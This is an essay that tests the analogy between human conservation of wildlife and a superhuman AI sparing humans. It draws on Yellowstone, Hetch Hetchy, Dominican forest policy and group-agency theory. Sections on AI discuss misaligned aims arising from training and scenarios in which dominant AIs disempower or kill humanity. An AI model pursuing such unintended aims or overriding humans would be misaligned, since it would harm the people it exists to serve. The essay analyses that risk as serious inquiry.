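# Conservation as the outcome of political contest among humans, and what it implies for AI

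## The appeal to conservation and the reply to it

Conservation is the protection of wild species and their habitats, mostly from people. Humans could wipe out nearly any large animal, and they have wiped out many. They have also set land aside, made it a crime to kill certain animals and signed treaties against trading in them. Some people in debates about artificial intelligence draw an analogy from this mixed record. If AI systems become far more capable than people, they argue, humans would stand to AI roughly as pandas now stand to humans. Since humans protect pandas and set aside parks for them, perhaps AI would protect humans.

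Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, argued this way in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk had claimed that an AI whose mission was to understand the universe would want humanity to continue. Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe, yet they don't expand the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees, and that although humans could exterminate them all, "we've chosen not to do so". He hopes for more than a reserve, and said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation. But he also called it foolish to assume that people could keep control once machine intelligence outweighed biological intelligence a million to one. On his view, then, humanity's future would depend on the machines' values. UnHerd (2023) reported him making the same comparison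 three years earlier, to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

James Lovelock (2020) made a version of the appeal to conservation in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*. Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and the planet together keep the Earth habitable. By "cyborgs" he meant intelligent beings that will have designed and built themselves from today's AI. He thought they might put live humans on display, much as Kew Gardens displays plants to Londoners, and he did not think this was anything to fear.

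The same facts can equally support a warning, and Musk has used them both ways. In another interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he describes how one primate became much smarter than the rest and pushed them "into a very small habitat". Edoardo Campanella (2024), who calls this the gorilla problem, writes that gorillas and humans share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed a much bigger brain and now run the world.

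Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they call the hope that AI would preserve us as we preserve nature wishful thinking, partly because the human drive to preserve nature is contingent and selective.

This hope often appears alongside a different one, that AI will preserve life because it is useful. The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin, in *Good News for Earth*, suggests that AI needs energy and information, that a living planet will always hold more information than a dead one, and that a superintelligence might therefore sustain a diverse biosphere with humans "among the conserved species". *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a 2018 post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet,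 makes a similar argument: a coral reef is a large store of data, and a very intelligent machine would not destroy data that might prove useful. Lovelock, too, expected the cyborgs to need organic life at first, to keep the planet cool.

These arguments depend on humans being useful, so they would apply even to an AI that cared about nobody, as long as it had no substitute that took fewer resources. Valuing humans means wanting them to survive or do well for their own sake, not only because they are useful. Musk's appeal to conservation is about this motive, since people don't keep chimpanzee sanctuaries for what the chimpanzees produce.

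### What humans have protected

Three institutions carry most of the weight when people cite humanity's record.

A national park is an area that a government sets aside by law for its scenery, wildlife or history. The government forbids or limits settlement, logging, mining and hunting there but lets visitors in. In 1872 the US Congress created Yellowstone, which historians usually count as the first national park.

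The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 directs the federal government to list species at risk of extinction and makes it illegal to kill, harm or sell endangered animals without a permit. Federal agencies must also make sure that nothing they fund, license or carry out is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species.

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, came into force on 1 July 1975 and had 185 parties by February 2025, according to the charity IFAW's *Policy Conventions & Agreements*. Its members restrict international trade in more than 38,000 species, by the conservation organisation WWF's count, and ban international commercial trade in the most endangered ones, such as tigers and gorillas.

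### The reply

Musk said that "we" chose not to exterminate the chimpanzees. The reply is that humanity is not a unitary agent (a person or group that acts on one consistent set of aims) and never made this choice collectively. Some people wanted chimpanzees protected, others wanted the forest or the meat, and in certain places the protectors got their way. On this account, park systems and treaties are concessions that some humans won from others.

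*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* (2026) raises the same question about the future. It responds to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which nature and historic preserves cover 99% of the world by 2036, while robots do the heavy industry elsewhere. The essay notes that nature preserves now cover 18.43% and that conservation is slow and expensive. It asks who is pushing to protect the other 80 percentage points, and what happens to people who would rather stay where they live. Humans are still in charge in this scenario, so it differs from the case of AI sparing humans. But the same objection applies to both, because a forecast of mass protection is incomplete unless it identifies who would push for it.

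Set out in full, the reply has five premises.

1. Humans dominate other species, and in some cases they restrain themselves.
2. Those restraints were outcomes of contests among people. Humanity did not choose them as one agent.
3. The winners had reasons to want the protection, and they had the means to bind the losers.
4. So power alone does not produce restraint. A divided humanity with some advocates for other species in it did.
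5. AI would show similar restraint only if AI interests are plural, some of them value humans, and those that do can bind the rest.

Restraint here means sparing something one has the power to take or destroy. A fish that survives because no net reaches it is not evidence of restraint. Both sides of the AI debate accept that humans dominate and sometimes show restraint, but they disagree about how much that restraint amounts to. Even the 18.43% is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, since many of those areas are very lightly managed and some may contain industry.

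A contest is a dispute among people with opposed interests, settled by votes, courts, bargaining or pressure. The claim that protection came out of contests is historical, and it would be in doubt if the major protections had faced no serious opponents, or if rulers had granted them without anyone pressing for them.

The winners needed a rule that also bound their opponents because private affection can't protect whales as it protects some horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining horses were either still useful or owned by people who happened to love horses. A horse lover can buy a horse and feed it, even if the neighbours are indifferent to it. Whales in the open sea can't be protected this way because they are under open access, which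 means that any one actor can exploit them without the consent of the others. If ninety-nine captains leave the whales alone, the hundredth finds more of them to kill. Protecting whales therefore requires a rule that is enforced even against those who oppose it.

CITES shows what enforcement can look like. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2014) explains that the treaty's decisions are legally binding on the governments that sign it. A government can, however, file a reservation that frees it from a particular listing. U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2014) describes how inspectors at ports compare shipments with standardised permits. Importers need the permit even if they see no value in conservation.

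The word "reasons" in the premise about winners also covers motives other than love of the animals. One commenter on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* observes that assembling enough supporters for conservation has historically taken "some strange compromises and contortions": tourism is often an easy sell locally, while benefits such as clean air are large in total but too diffuse to move the people who decide. The fifth premise is narrower because it requires AI systems that value humans, whereas the historical premise requires only people with some motive for wanting the protection. Anyone making the argument has to decide whether AI systems with mixed or selfish motives could help form a winning coalition, as hotel owners and railways might for a park.

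The conclusion that "power alone does not produce restraint" rests on a comparison of outcomes. In a fight over a forest, the loggers and the people trying to stop them all belong to the dominant species, and humans have the same power over the forest whether the trees stand or fall. The difference between the two outcomes must therefore come from what each side wanted and which side won. An advocate here means a person or body that presses for the protection of a party that cannot take part in the decision. Trees and chimpanzees cannot take part, so without advocates they have no side in the contest.

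### Carrying it over to AI

The last premise puts humans in the position of chimpanzees, and not everyone agrees that they would be in it. Revkin reports that Gray Cox, a philosopher at the College of the Atlantic, wants people to give up on managing AI and negotiate a mutually sustaining relationship with it. As negotiators, humans would be parties to the decision and, unlike chimpanzees, could speak for themselves. Lovelock thought such talks almost impossible to imagine, because the machines would see people the way people see plants, as things that hardly move. If he was right, humans would need advocates among the AIs.

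Whether they would get any depends on what the AIs want, and developers do not fully control that. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. This can happen without malice or a programming mistake. Developers don't write a modern AI's aims into it directly. They train it by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and different sets of aims can produce the same good behaviour. A system rewarded when users are pleased might end up aiming at their welfare, their approval, or something stranger that coincided with both during training. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI which acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice. But misalignment is not the same as hostility to humans, since a misaligned AI might still value people, and an AI with exactly the aims its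 developers intended might not, if valuing people was not among them.

The reply also requires a plurality of AI interests, meaning that several AI systems hold power and have different aims. People who write about AI risk call a world unipolar when one actor holds the power and multipolar when several actors share it, but a multipolar world doesn't necessarily have a plurality of AI interests. Software can be copied, so many AIs may share the same aims. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. A million copies with the same aims add up to one interest. By the same reasoning, ten AIs controlled by ten different actors could also amount to one interest if they all had the same aims.

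People who make the argument can mean any of three things, which differ in how much they claim for plurality. Evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

They can mean that AI will not spare humans without plurality. The words "only if" in the fifth premise commit the argument to this. A single AI that held all the power, valued humans and left them alone would be a counterexample, and Musk's hope for an AI with the right values does not seem to require two of them. A defender can fall back on the word "similar" and say the premise concerns only the kind of restraint humans have shown, which came out of disputes. The lone benevolent AI would then be a different route to safety, and we could learn little about it from the history of conservation.

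The appeal to conservation can mean that plurality is sufficient, so that humans will be protected wherever several AIs with different aims hold power. Yudkowsky and Soares flatly reject this in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*. They argue that a thousand AIs that care about a thousand slightly different strange things include no advocate for people, and that at least some of the AIs would have to want flourishing humans in particular. The five premises do not treat plurality as enough either. They also require that some AIs value humans and are able to bind the rest, and someone might hold that this combination is sufficient even though plurality alone is not.

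Or they can mean that plurality makes restraint more likely. This is the most modest claim and the hardest to make precise, because it depends on what the alternative is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each AI independently has a 10% chance of valuing humans, and that an AI which values them will spare them if it can. If a single AI holds all the power, the chance of restraint is 10%, since it has no other AI to restrain. If ten AIs share power, the chance that at least one values humans is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the AIs that do must then prevail over those that don't. If the chance of that is *q*, the chance of restraint is 0.65 × *q*, which exceeds 10% only when *q* is above roughly 15%.

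Yudkowsky and Soares also use the figure of one in ten when they grant, for argument's sake, that having many AIs could help. They say that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that left humanity a tenth of the universe, but they think developers are nowhere near that rate. Whether the AIs' values are independent matters as much as the rate. If every company trains its AI in much the same way on much the same text, the ten AIs may have similar values. In the extreme case, either all of them value humans or none does, and the chance of restraint is again 10%, however many AIs there are.

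## What it means for humanity to choose something

When Musk said that "we've chosen" not to exterminate chimpanzees, he treated humanity as something that can choose. Some groups can, and people usually mean it literally when they say that a company chose to close a factory or that France chose nuclear power. So the reply to Musk needs a way to tell groups that act as one agent from groups that don't. Pointing out that humanity consists of many people with different opinions isn't enough, because the same is true of France.

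### When a group is one agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents over and above the people who compose them. They say an agent has representational states, which depict how the world is, and motivational states, which move it to act. In a person these are roughly beliefs and desires. An agent must also be able to process these states and act on them with at least minimal rationality, so that its beliefs mostly fit together and its actions fit its beliefs and aims. List and Pettit define agency by function, so a company's business plan can serve as a desire whether or not the company feels anything.

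The rationality requirement is harder for groups to meet than one might expect. Suppose a council of three has to decide whether to close a forest to logging to protect a rare owl. All three members agree that the council should close the forest if and only if the owls are dying out and logging harms them. They vote as follows.

| | Are the owls dying out? | Does logging harm them? | Should the council close the forest? |
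|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. Ben thinks the owls are dying of a disease, so closing the forest would be pointless. Carla thinks logging kills some owls but plenty remain. Yet majorities hold that the owls are dying out, that logging harms them, and that the forest should stay open. Together, these views contradict the rule that everyone on the council accepts. This is called the discursive dilemma, in which majorities on each premise can contradict the majority on the conclusion.

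The council can resolve this contradiction by adopting a voting procedure. If the members vote only on the two factual questions and let the decision follow, it closes the forest although two of the three oppose closing it. If they vote only on the closure, logging continues although a majority rejects each of the two possible reasons for allowing it. The members hold the same opinions in both cases, so what "the council" wants depends partly on its rules.

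List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that turn members' views on connected questions into views of the group, and set three conditions. The procedure must accept any consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. No procedure can meet all three conditions and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views, so a group that wants to be coherent has to give something up. The council that votes only on the facts no longer counts votes on the closure itself, and a dictatorship gives up equal weight. The theorem started a small field and, as Mongin (2018) notes, was soon superseded by others.

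States have procedures for making collective choices. A legislature passes laws, courts decide which law prevails when two conflict, and a government signs treaties in the country's name. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the members of a group agent must acquiesce in the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", such as the outcome of a voting procedure. The group can then make commitments and honour them. This acquiescence must be intentional, but it need not always be voluntary. A taxpayer who voted against a national park but pays for it anyway has acquiesced in this sense.

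Humanity has no assembly that decides for everyone, and nobody can sign on its behalf. Some people guard chimpanzees while others hunt them for meat, and no office is responsible for resolving the inconsistency. The CITES treaty is about as close as wildlife protection gets to a decision by all of humanity, but governments can stay out of it.

A democratic world state might one day meet the conditions for group agency, though Yellowstone and CITES came about without one. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos*, ask whether the world's population could form a demos, a people capable of governing itself, and treat this as a question about agency. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, counts biodiversity loss among the challenges that expose the weakness of existing international institutions.

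Humanity fails the test for agency because nothing functions as its beliefs and aims, in the way that statutes and budgets do for a state. The fact that nobody agreed to found it isn't enough to disqualify it. A defender of Musk's "we" might say that a group can be an agent even if its members never meant to form one, and this view has some support. According to an overview of the debate, also titled *Group Agency*, most scholars require a group intention, but List and Pettit allow that a group agent can exist without a joint intention in certain circumstances.

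A state can therefore choose, as one agent, to protect a forest, even if its choice results from a fight among its citizens. "The United States chose to protect wolves" may be literally true, even though many ranchers hated the decision. The reply to Musk is that humanity did not choose. Its only claim about states is that their choices came out of contests.

### How to recognise a contest

Four signs help distinguish a protection won through political contest from one that expressed a common will, though all four can mislead. A contest should leave recorded opposition, a narrow or conditional win, advocates without whom the protection would have failed, and a reversal when the coalition changes. A common will should leave the opposite signs, including little objection from people who were free to object and little need for supporters to bargain.

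Recorded opposition shows that support for the protection was not unanimous, but not how many people objected or whether they had any chance of winning. A lack of recorded opposition shows even less. *Exploring the Relationship Between Local Support and the Success of Protected Areas* (Holmes, 2013) describes a reserve of 32 square kilometres that the Dominican government created in 1989 to save a rare magnolia and the cloud forest around it. In the village Holmes surveyed, 92% of households had been farming in that forest. The forestry police gave the villagers a month to stop, and they did. Holmes found that they feared the police, who were notoriously violent, and that the order came too suddenly for them to organise. They had also been promised jobs and compensation. A historian who looked only for protests in 1989 would conclude that the villagers were content. Some years later, when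 they had realised that the reserve's guards were less dangerous than the police, they began to resist.

Exemptions, delays and compensation in a conservation law suggest that its opponents had power, because supporters don't usually concede such things unless they have to. A lopsided vote, like the almost unanimous one for the US Endangered Species Act in 1973, is poor evidence of a common will, because legislators may vote for a law before anyone has worked out whom it will hurt. When a vote is close, people may have been arguing over who should pay rather than about the animals.

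Nobody can directly observe whether a protection would have failed without certain advocates. In *One Island, Two Peoples, Two Histories*, a chapter of *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond credits the first Dominican forest reserve to a lawyer, Juan Bautista Pérez Rancier, and a physician and surveyor, Miguel Canela y Lázaro. They lobbied the Santiago chamber of commerce to buy land and tried to raise money from the public, and in 1927 a government contribution completed the purchase. Perhaps someone else would have secured the reserve a few years later without them. The best evidence that they were needed would be a similar forest nearby that had no such advocates and disappeared. Even that would show only that general goodwill was not enough, not that anyone opposed the reserve, because a popular cause also needs someone to do the paperwork.

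Reversal is the strongest of these signs, because a common will is unlikely to disappear on the day a new president takes office. But protections are also sometimes reversed because people change their minds, or because a war or famine changes what they are able to protect. A protection that lasts is weak evidence of a common will, because the people who win one often make it hard to undo.

### Protection by a single ruler

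Kings and dictators have protected forests by decree, without a vote or a campaign. These cases should be the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks that restraint comes from political contest among humans.

Białowieża, on the border between Poland and Belarus, is among the last old lowland forests in Europe. DW's *A look back* (2012) dates its protection to the early fifteenth century, when it became a hunting reserve for the Polish kings, who banned felling so that the wildlife would stay. Samojlik (2007) points out that neighbouring forests, such as Kamieniec and Tokary, are now known only from old documents. This fairly good natural comparison suggests that Białowieża survived because of the royal hunt.

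DW's statement that the forest remained intact for hundreds of years oversimplifies its history. Belovezhskaya Pushcha National Park, which manages the Belarusian side, dates a law protecting the royal hunting grounds to 1558, but also reports potash and iron production under the same king and deforestation from the end of that century. In 1639 royal officials surveyed the forests to see whether they could exploit them more intensively. The crown had several uses for Białowieża, and only hunting required bison.

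The kings also required nobles and clergy who wanted to use the forest to apply for a right of entry. By the late eighteenth century the crown employed a hierarchy of foresters, rangers and beaters to guard the forest and run the hunts. After Russia took over, the tsars gradually turned it into a private hunting ground, exterminating the predators and restricting logging. Former state peasants fought the administration over their traditional use of the forest. When the tsars' rule collapsed in the First World War, soldiers and poachers killed the last of the bison, and by the early 1920s none lived wild there.

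Joaquín Balaguer, who had served the dictator Rafael Trujillo, ruled the Dominican Republic from 1966 to 1978 and again from 1986 to 1996, mostly through rigged elections. According to Diamond, he banned all commercial logging soon after taking office and closed every sawmill in the country. Rich families moved their operations to remote areas and ran their sawmills at night. Balaguer moved enforcement from the agriculture department to the army, and in 1967 soldiers raided a large illegal camp and killed a dozen loggers. In the 1990s his troops expelled thousands of squatters from one national park and bulldozed the luxury houses of wealthy Dominicans in another. To reduce demand for local wood, he also opened the market to foreign timber and subsidised gas so that people would stop cooking with charcoal.

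Forest protection weakened when Balaguer was not in charge. Trujillo had logged heavily himself but stopped other people from logging. After his assassination in 1961, squatters and wealthy families moved into the forests. Juan Bosch, the elected president, tried to persuade the loggers to spare the pines that protected the watersheds of two planned dams, and the loggers joined the coalition that overthrew him. Between Balaguer's two periods in power, other presidents reopened some of the logging camps and sawmills, and he began closing them again on his first day back. In 2000, aged 94 and blind, he helped to defeat a plan to shrink the reserves. He and the president-elect attached a rider to the plan that gave the reserve system the force of law. Until then, the system had rested on executive orders.

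Three of the four signs are plainly there: opposition, reversal, and an advocate who seems to have been indispensable. The win was also conditional, in that Balaguer let his supporters dig gravel from riverbeds and sometimes backed down when he met resistance. Even as a strongman, he needed the support of the generals and the rich families. Diamond concludes that he pushed environmental policy as hard as he could without losing too many votes or provoking a coup.

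The anthropologist Timothy Schwartz (2010) doubts that Balaguer's own will explains so much. In *Dominican Republic*, he objects that Diamond, in writing of societies choosing to fail or survive, treats society as a real thing that can make choices. This is close to the objection to Musk's "we". Schwartz thinks that the United States, which had invaded in 1965 and then backed Balaguer, wanted farmers off the land and into urban factories, and that the parks served this purpose. He accepts Diamond's account of what Balaguer did, but his account of the motive is conjecture, because he cites no documents showing that American officials planned the parks. Diamond asked 20 Dominicans why Balaguer acted as he did and got 20 different answers. His best guess is that Balaguer really cared about the environment.

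Holmes (2010), in *The Rich, the Powerful and the Endangered*, offers a better-supported correction. He attributes the country's extraordinary level of protection to a small network of well-connected people. Balaguer's head of forestry, for example, discussed the magnolia reserve with the president of a conservation foundation whose directors included bankers, judges, newspaper editors and a cardinal. The foundation then drafted the proposal that the government accepted. Balaguer also heard from foreign advocates. DR1's *1996 Travel News Archive* (1996) reports that he took recommendations from the International Union for Conservation of Nature into account when he closed several tourist areas to hotel building. Holmes also warns that Dominican conservation is less widespread and less effective than Diamond suggests.

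The losers in conservation disputes sometimes wanted to protect the forest too. In India Environment Portal's *The spirit of los Haitises*, a 65-year-old farmer facing eviction from the Los Haitises region says that he and his neighbours had planted trees and set up reforestation committees before the government threatened to move them. His dispute with the government was largely about who should live there.

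Bhutan comes closest to protection without a fight. Its 2008 constitution requires at least 60% of the country to remain under forest for all time. The fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, ordered the constitution drafted in 2001, and the first elected parliament adopted it. Forest covered roughly 70% of Bhutan at the time, so the requirement by itself took nothing from anyone, and it led to nothing like the Dominican gunfights. But it also binds future parliaments and voters who may prefer timber or farmland, so its drafters evidently expected opponents even if they met few.

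These cases support the first half of the reply's fourth premise, that power alone does not produce restraint. Trujillo and Balaguer had similar power over the same pine forests, but Trujillo used it to monopolize the timber trade and Balaguer used it to shut the trade down. The second half of the premise credits restraint to a divided humanity in which some people advocate for other species, but in the Dominican Republic division was mostly the problem. The forest did worst in the years when no one could restrain the loggers. Diamond saw something similar in New Guinea, where he expected better environmental policy in the democratic east but found that the Indonesian dictatorship in the west had built the more effective park system.

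A more accurate premise would be that restraint requires someone who wants the thing protected and can stop everyone else from taking it. A divided society may be more likely to contain such a person, and to keep the protection going after that person dies, but other kinds of society can produce one too. The rulers did have to overcome other people, so their protections count as contests if a night raid counts as pressure. But they had to do so only because other people were there. If Balaguer had been alone on the island, he could have saved the forest by leaving it alone. The lone benevolent AI, the counterexample to the "only if" in the fifth premise, could do the same.

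### Is every choice a contest?

Someone could object that anyone who looks for a contest behind a choice will find one. A man who gives up smoking wants a cigarette and also wants to live, and after a struggle one desire wins. He may even show all four signs: he complains, he quits on condition that he can still smoke at weddings, he would have failed without his fear of cancer, and he relapses when his mood changes. If this is a contest too, then every choice is one, and saying that conservation came out of contests is trivial.

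But a smoker's craving can't act independently of him after he throws away the packet. The loggers whom Balaguer overruled still had trucks, sawmills and friends in the army, and they kept pursuing their own aims, so the forest needed guards. The smoker also suffers the craving and gets the extra years of life himself, whereas the villagers around the magnolia reserve lost their fields to save a tree that other people cared about. When the winners and losers are separate people, it makes sense to ask whether the winners owe the losers compensation.

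The line between individuals and groups is not perfectly sharp, because unity comes in degrees. Some theorists model a single mind as an economy of subagents, and an addict who hides the bottle from himself behaves a little like a government. A well-run state may be more consistent than many individuals. The reply to Musk depends only on the claim that humanity has very little unity.

Even if the objector were right that humanity spared the chimpanzees as a single mind would, after an inner struggle, it would still matter which motive won and why it was strong enough to win. Musk's hope depends on an AI having a similar motive that is strong enough, and calling the human struggle internal doesn't make that more likely.

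## National parks

Members of the US Congress introduced a bill to create Yellowstone National Park in both chambers on 18 December 1871, and President Ulysses Grant signed it on 1 March 1872. Nobody in the House of Representatives made a speech directly against it, but 65 members voted no, against 115 in favour. The vote followed a winter of lobbying, much of it on behalf of a railway.

### Yellowstone in 1872

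At least three people proposed reserving Yellowstone for the public between 1865 and 1870, without success, according to the National Park Service's *Yellowstone National Park*, a history by Aubrey Haines. In October 1871, the geologist Ferdinand Hayden returned from leading a government survey of Yellowstone and received a letter on the stationery of Jay Cooke & Co., the bankers of the Northern Pacific Railroad. The writer passed on a congressman's idea that Congress should reserve the geysers as a public park forever, and asked whether Hayden would recommend this in his official report, which he agreed to do.

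Cooke wrote to the railway's engineer in Montana to check that a park would not conflict with the company's federal land grant. He wanted to act before squatters and claimants got in because, in arranging facilities for tourists, "we can probably deal much better with the government" than with individuals. The engineer replied that the geysers lay outside the grant and advised him to support the park.

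The railway's allies summoned Nathaniel Langford, who had explored Yellowstone in 1870, to help with the campaign in Washington. Hayden exhibited photographs and specimens, and someone put 400 copies of a magazine with Langford's articles on congressmen's desks. According to Megan Kate Nelson's *The Big Business Politics Behind the Formation of Yellowstone National Park* (Time, 2022), Cooke also sent his brother Henry, a friend of President Grant, to talk to Grant and several congressmen. Montana businessmen lobbied too, hoping the park would bring settlers and capital to their territory.

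This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the advocates were needed. The same idea had made no progress without them, but Congress now also had Hayden's survey to look at, and someone else might have sponsored protection for the geysers within a few years.

Most of the objections came from people who thought the West was for settlers. Senator Cornelius Cole of California doubted that the land was useless for farming, and asked why Congress should protect it from occupation if nobody could occupy it anyway. A Californian newspaper that Nelson quotes called it un-American to set aside so much land for "the exclusive delights of the rich". In Helena, Montana, the *Rocky Mountain Gazette* predicted that the park would keep the region a wilderness and that nearby towns would lose their tourist trade. The railway also wanted tourists, but it backed the park because it expected the park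 to attract them.

In the National Park Service's *Early History of Yellowstone National Park and Its Relation to National Park Policies*, Louis Cramton counts 97 Republicans among the 115 members who voted for the bill and 52 Democrats among the 65 who voted against it. A leading Democrat had demanded the roll call, and Cramton acknowledges that the split may have been purely partisan. The vote therefore shows that the bill had opponents, but it is a poor guide to how many Americans opposed the park.

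The supporters also had to promise that Congress could undo the decision. When Congress gave Yosemite Valley to California as a public park in 1864, it made the grant inalienable for all time. The Yellowstone Act has no such clause. Senator Lyman Trumbull told his colleagues that they could repeal it "if it is in anybody's way", and Representative Henry Dawes, who led support for the bill in the House, said the government could put the land to another use whenever that seemed better. Congress gave Yellowstone no money until 1877.

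The act that created Yellowstone was hardly about animals. It established a "pleasuring-ground for the benefit and enjoyment of the people" and called for the preservation of its timber, minerals and natural curiosities. It prohibited only the "wanton destruction" of fish and game and killing them for profit, so visitors could still hunt for food. Musk's appeal to conservation depends on people valuing other creatures for their own sake, but most of those who got Yellowstone through Congress wanted to preserve scenery or attract railroad passengers.

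### Did the land have any other use?

Hayden had told Congress that Yellowstone's winters were too severe for livestock, that crops there were doubtful and that nobody was likely to find valuable minerals. Supporters of the bill repeated this constantly. Senator John Conness had made the same case for Yosemite in 1864, calling it "for all public purposes worthless". The historian Alfred Runte, in *National Parks* (1979), concluded that Congress had an unwritten policy of creating national parks only on land that seemed to have no value for logging, mining, grazing or farming, and of keeping them only as long as the land still seemed worthless for those uses.

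Runte's evidence from Yosemite is stronger than his evidence from Yellowstone. From 1884 promoters repeatedly asked to run a railway across a corner of Yellowstone to some gold mines. Congress refused each time, which Runte attributes to the disappointing quality of the mines. He may be right, but Congress could also have refused in order to protect the park. At Yosemite, Congress created a national park of more than 1,500 square miles around the valley in 1890. In 1905 it took back 542 of them, which contained timber, grassland and mining claims, and added 113 square miles of high, rugged country in return. Even John Muir, the naturalist who campaigned for the park, had stressed in 1890 that its granite would never be good for agriculture.

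Richard Sellars (1983), in *National Parks: Worthless Lands or Competing Land Values?*, objected that Runte had defined both "park" and "worthless" too narrowly. Only about 15% of the places in the national park system were called national parks. The rest included a building on Wall Street and more than 36 acres of downtown Philadelphia. Tourism also had value, as the railways understood from the start, and so did the building plots a developer could have carved out of Yosemite Valley. Sellars thought Runte had taken supporters at their word when they called the land worthless to get their bills passed.

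Runte replied that the word "worthless" was Conness's, and that Congress had always used it to refer to natural resources. He wrote that the United States could get by without skyscrapers all over Central Park, but not without oil, timber and minerals. In a later edition of *National Parks* he stood by the thesis, but noted that what Congress considered worthless varied with time and place.

Sellars is surely right that land with a tourist trade is worth something, since the Northern Pacific would not have lobbied for it otherwise. But Runte's claim about extractive resources still holds, at least for the early parks in the West. Sellars's best counterexamples are the dams that engineers wanted to build at Echo Park, Marble Canyon and the Grand Canyon. The country gave up water and electricity for scenery in those cases, but that was in the 1950s and 1960s, when the parks had a federal agency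 and well-organised defenders.

If Runte is even partly right, people gave up little that they knew they wanted when they created the early parks. The parks are therefore weak evidence about how the powerful treat things they do want. Humans live on good farmland and use a great deal of water and energy, so an AI that spared humans might have to give up more than Congress did in 1872.

### Hetch Hetchy

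Hetch Hetchy is a glacial valley in Yosemite National Park. Muir called it "one of Nature's rarest and most precious mountain temples". San Francisco wanted to dam its narrow outlet and turn the valley into a reservoir. The city bought its water from a private company, Spring Valley, and after years of disputes over prices it wanted its own supply. The mountain water was exceptionally clean, and it fell far enough to generate electricity.

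At first, the Secretary of the Interior, who ran the national parks, had the power to decide about Hetch Hetchy. The National Park Service's *The Hetch Hetchy Timeline* shows how much the decision depended on who held the office.

| Secretary of the Interior | What he did about Hetch Hetchy |
|---|---|
| Ethan Hitchcock | Refused the city three times between 1903 and 1905 |
| James Garfield | Granted it reservoir rights in May 1908, provided that it used nearby Lake Eleanor to full capacity first |
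| Richard Ballinger | Told it in February 1910 to show why the valley should stay in the permit |
| Walter Fisher | Rejected its case on 1 March 1913 and required it to get approval from Congress |
| Franklin Lane, formerly San Francisco's own attorney | Took office on 4 March 1913 and supported the dam |

In February 1906 San Francisco's governing board voted to give up on the valley and look elsewhere for water. Two months later an earthquake and fire destroyed most of the city, and the case for a reliable water supply gained emotional force. Gifford Pinchot, the head of the US Forest Service, offered the city his help that May and later suggested that Garfield would be sympathetic. After Garfield granted the permit, the city asked Congress for immediate use of the valley, and Congress refused.

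Muir led the opposition as president of the Sierra Club, a Californian mountaineering and conservation society. The club was split, and one of its founders, Warren Olney, strongly supported the dam, according to FoundSF's *The Hetch Hetchy Story, Part I*. In 1909 a club director started a separate organisation, with Muir as its president, so that the opponents could campaign without waiting for their colleagues. In 1910 the club's members voted 581 to 161 to leave the valley alone.

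People all over the country wrote to Congress about the Hetch Hetchy dam. Most of the petitions in favour that survive in the National Archives' *Hetch Hetchy Environmental Debates* came from San Francisco, including some from its Swedish clubs and a fund for firemen's widows and orphans. Women's clubs in New Hampshire and Massachusetts wrote against the dam. So did farmers from two Californian counties, who wanted the water for irrigation. James Phelan, a former mayor of San Francisco, told a House committee in 1913 that Californians rather resented hearing from outsiders about the beauties of California.

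In testimony from those hearings, reproduced on History Matters, a website for history teachers, both sides claimed to be defending conservation. Pinchot, by then the best-known conservationist in the country, said that "the fundamental principle of the whole conservation policy is that of use", meaning that every piece of land should serve the most people in the best way. He granted that the valley should stay as it was if only the pleasure of its few visitors were at stake, but he thought the needs of a city were overwhelming. Robert Underwood Johnson, the magazine editor who had campaigned with Muir for the park, wrote to the committee that the dam threatened "the fundamental principle of conservation". He argued that if local interests could take parts of a park when it suited them, all the parks would eventually be lost.

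People now usually call Pinchot's side conservationists and Muir's side preservationists. These labels make the dispute look more like a clash between users and lovers of nature than it was. Congressman William Kent, who supported the bill, had recently donated a redwood grove to the nation. Mr Whitman, who testified against it, told the committee that he had said nothing about nature and had tried to argue on practical grounds, mainly about how many people would want to camp there by 2000. The Sierra Club talked of new roads and hotels. Macmillan's *Progressives and Conservation* reports the historian Robert Righter's view that the outcome was a victory of water and power over tourism and recreation.

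Kent's case suggests that valuing a thing is not enough to save it. He had bought a forest so that nobody could cut it down, but he still supported flooding a valley because he thought something else mattered more.

The opponents' one very good argument was that the city could get its water elsewhere. In February 1913 army engineers reported that other sources were sufficient in quantity and quality, but that Hetch Hetchy would be about $20 million cheaper than any other feasible project. San Francisco had committed $70 million to its water supply. This time, sparing the valley would cost money, and Congress knew roughly how much. Johnson wrote that his side would willingly die for the lives or health of San Franciscans, but "we are not willing to die for their pockets".

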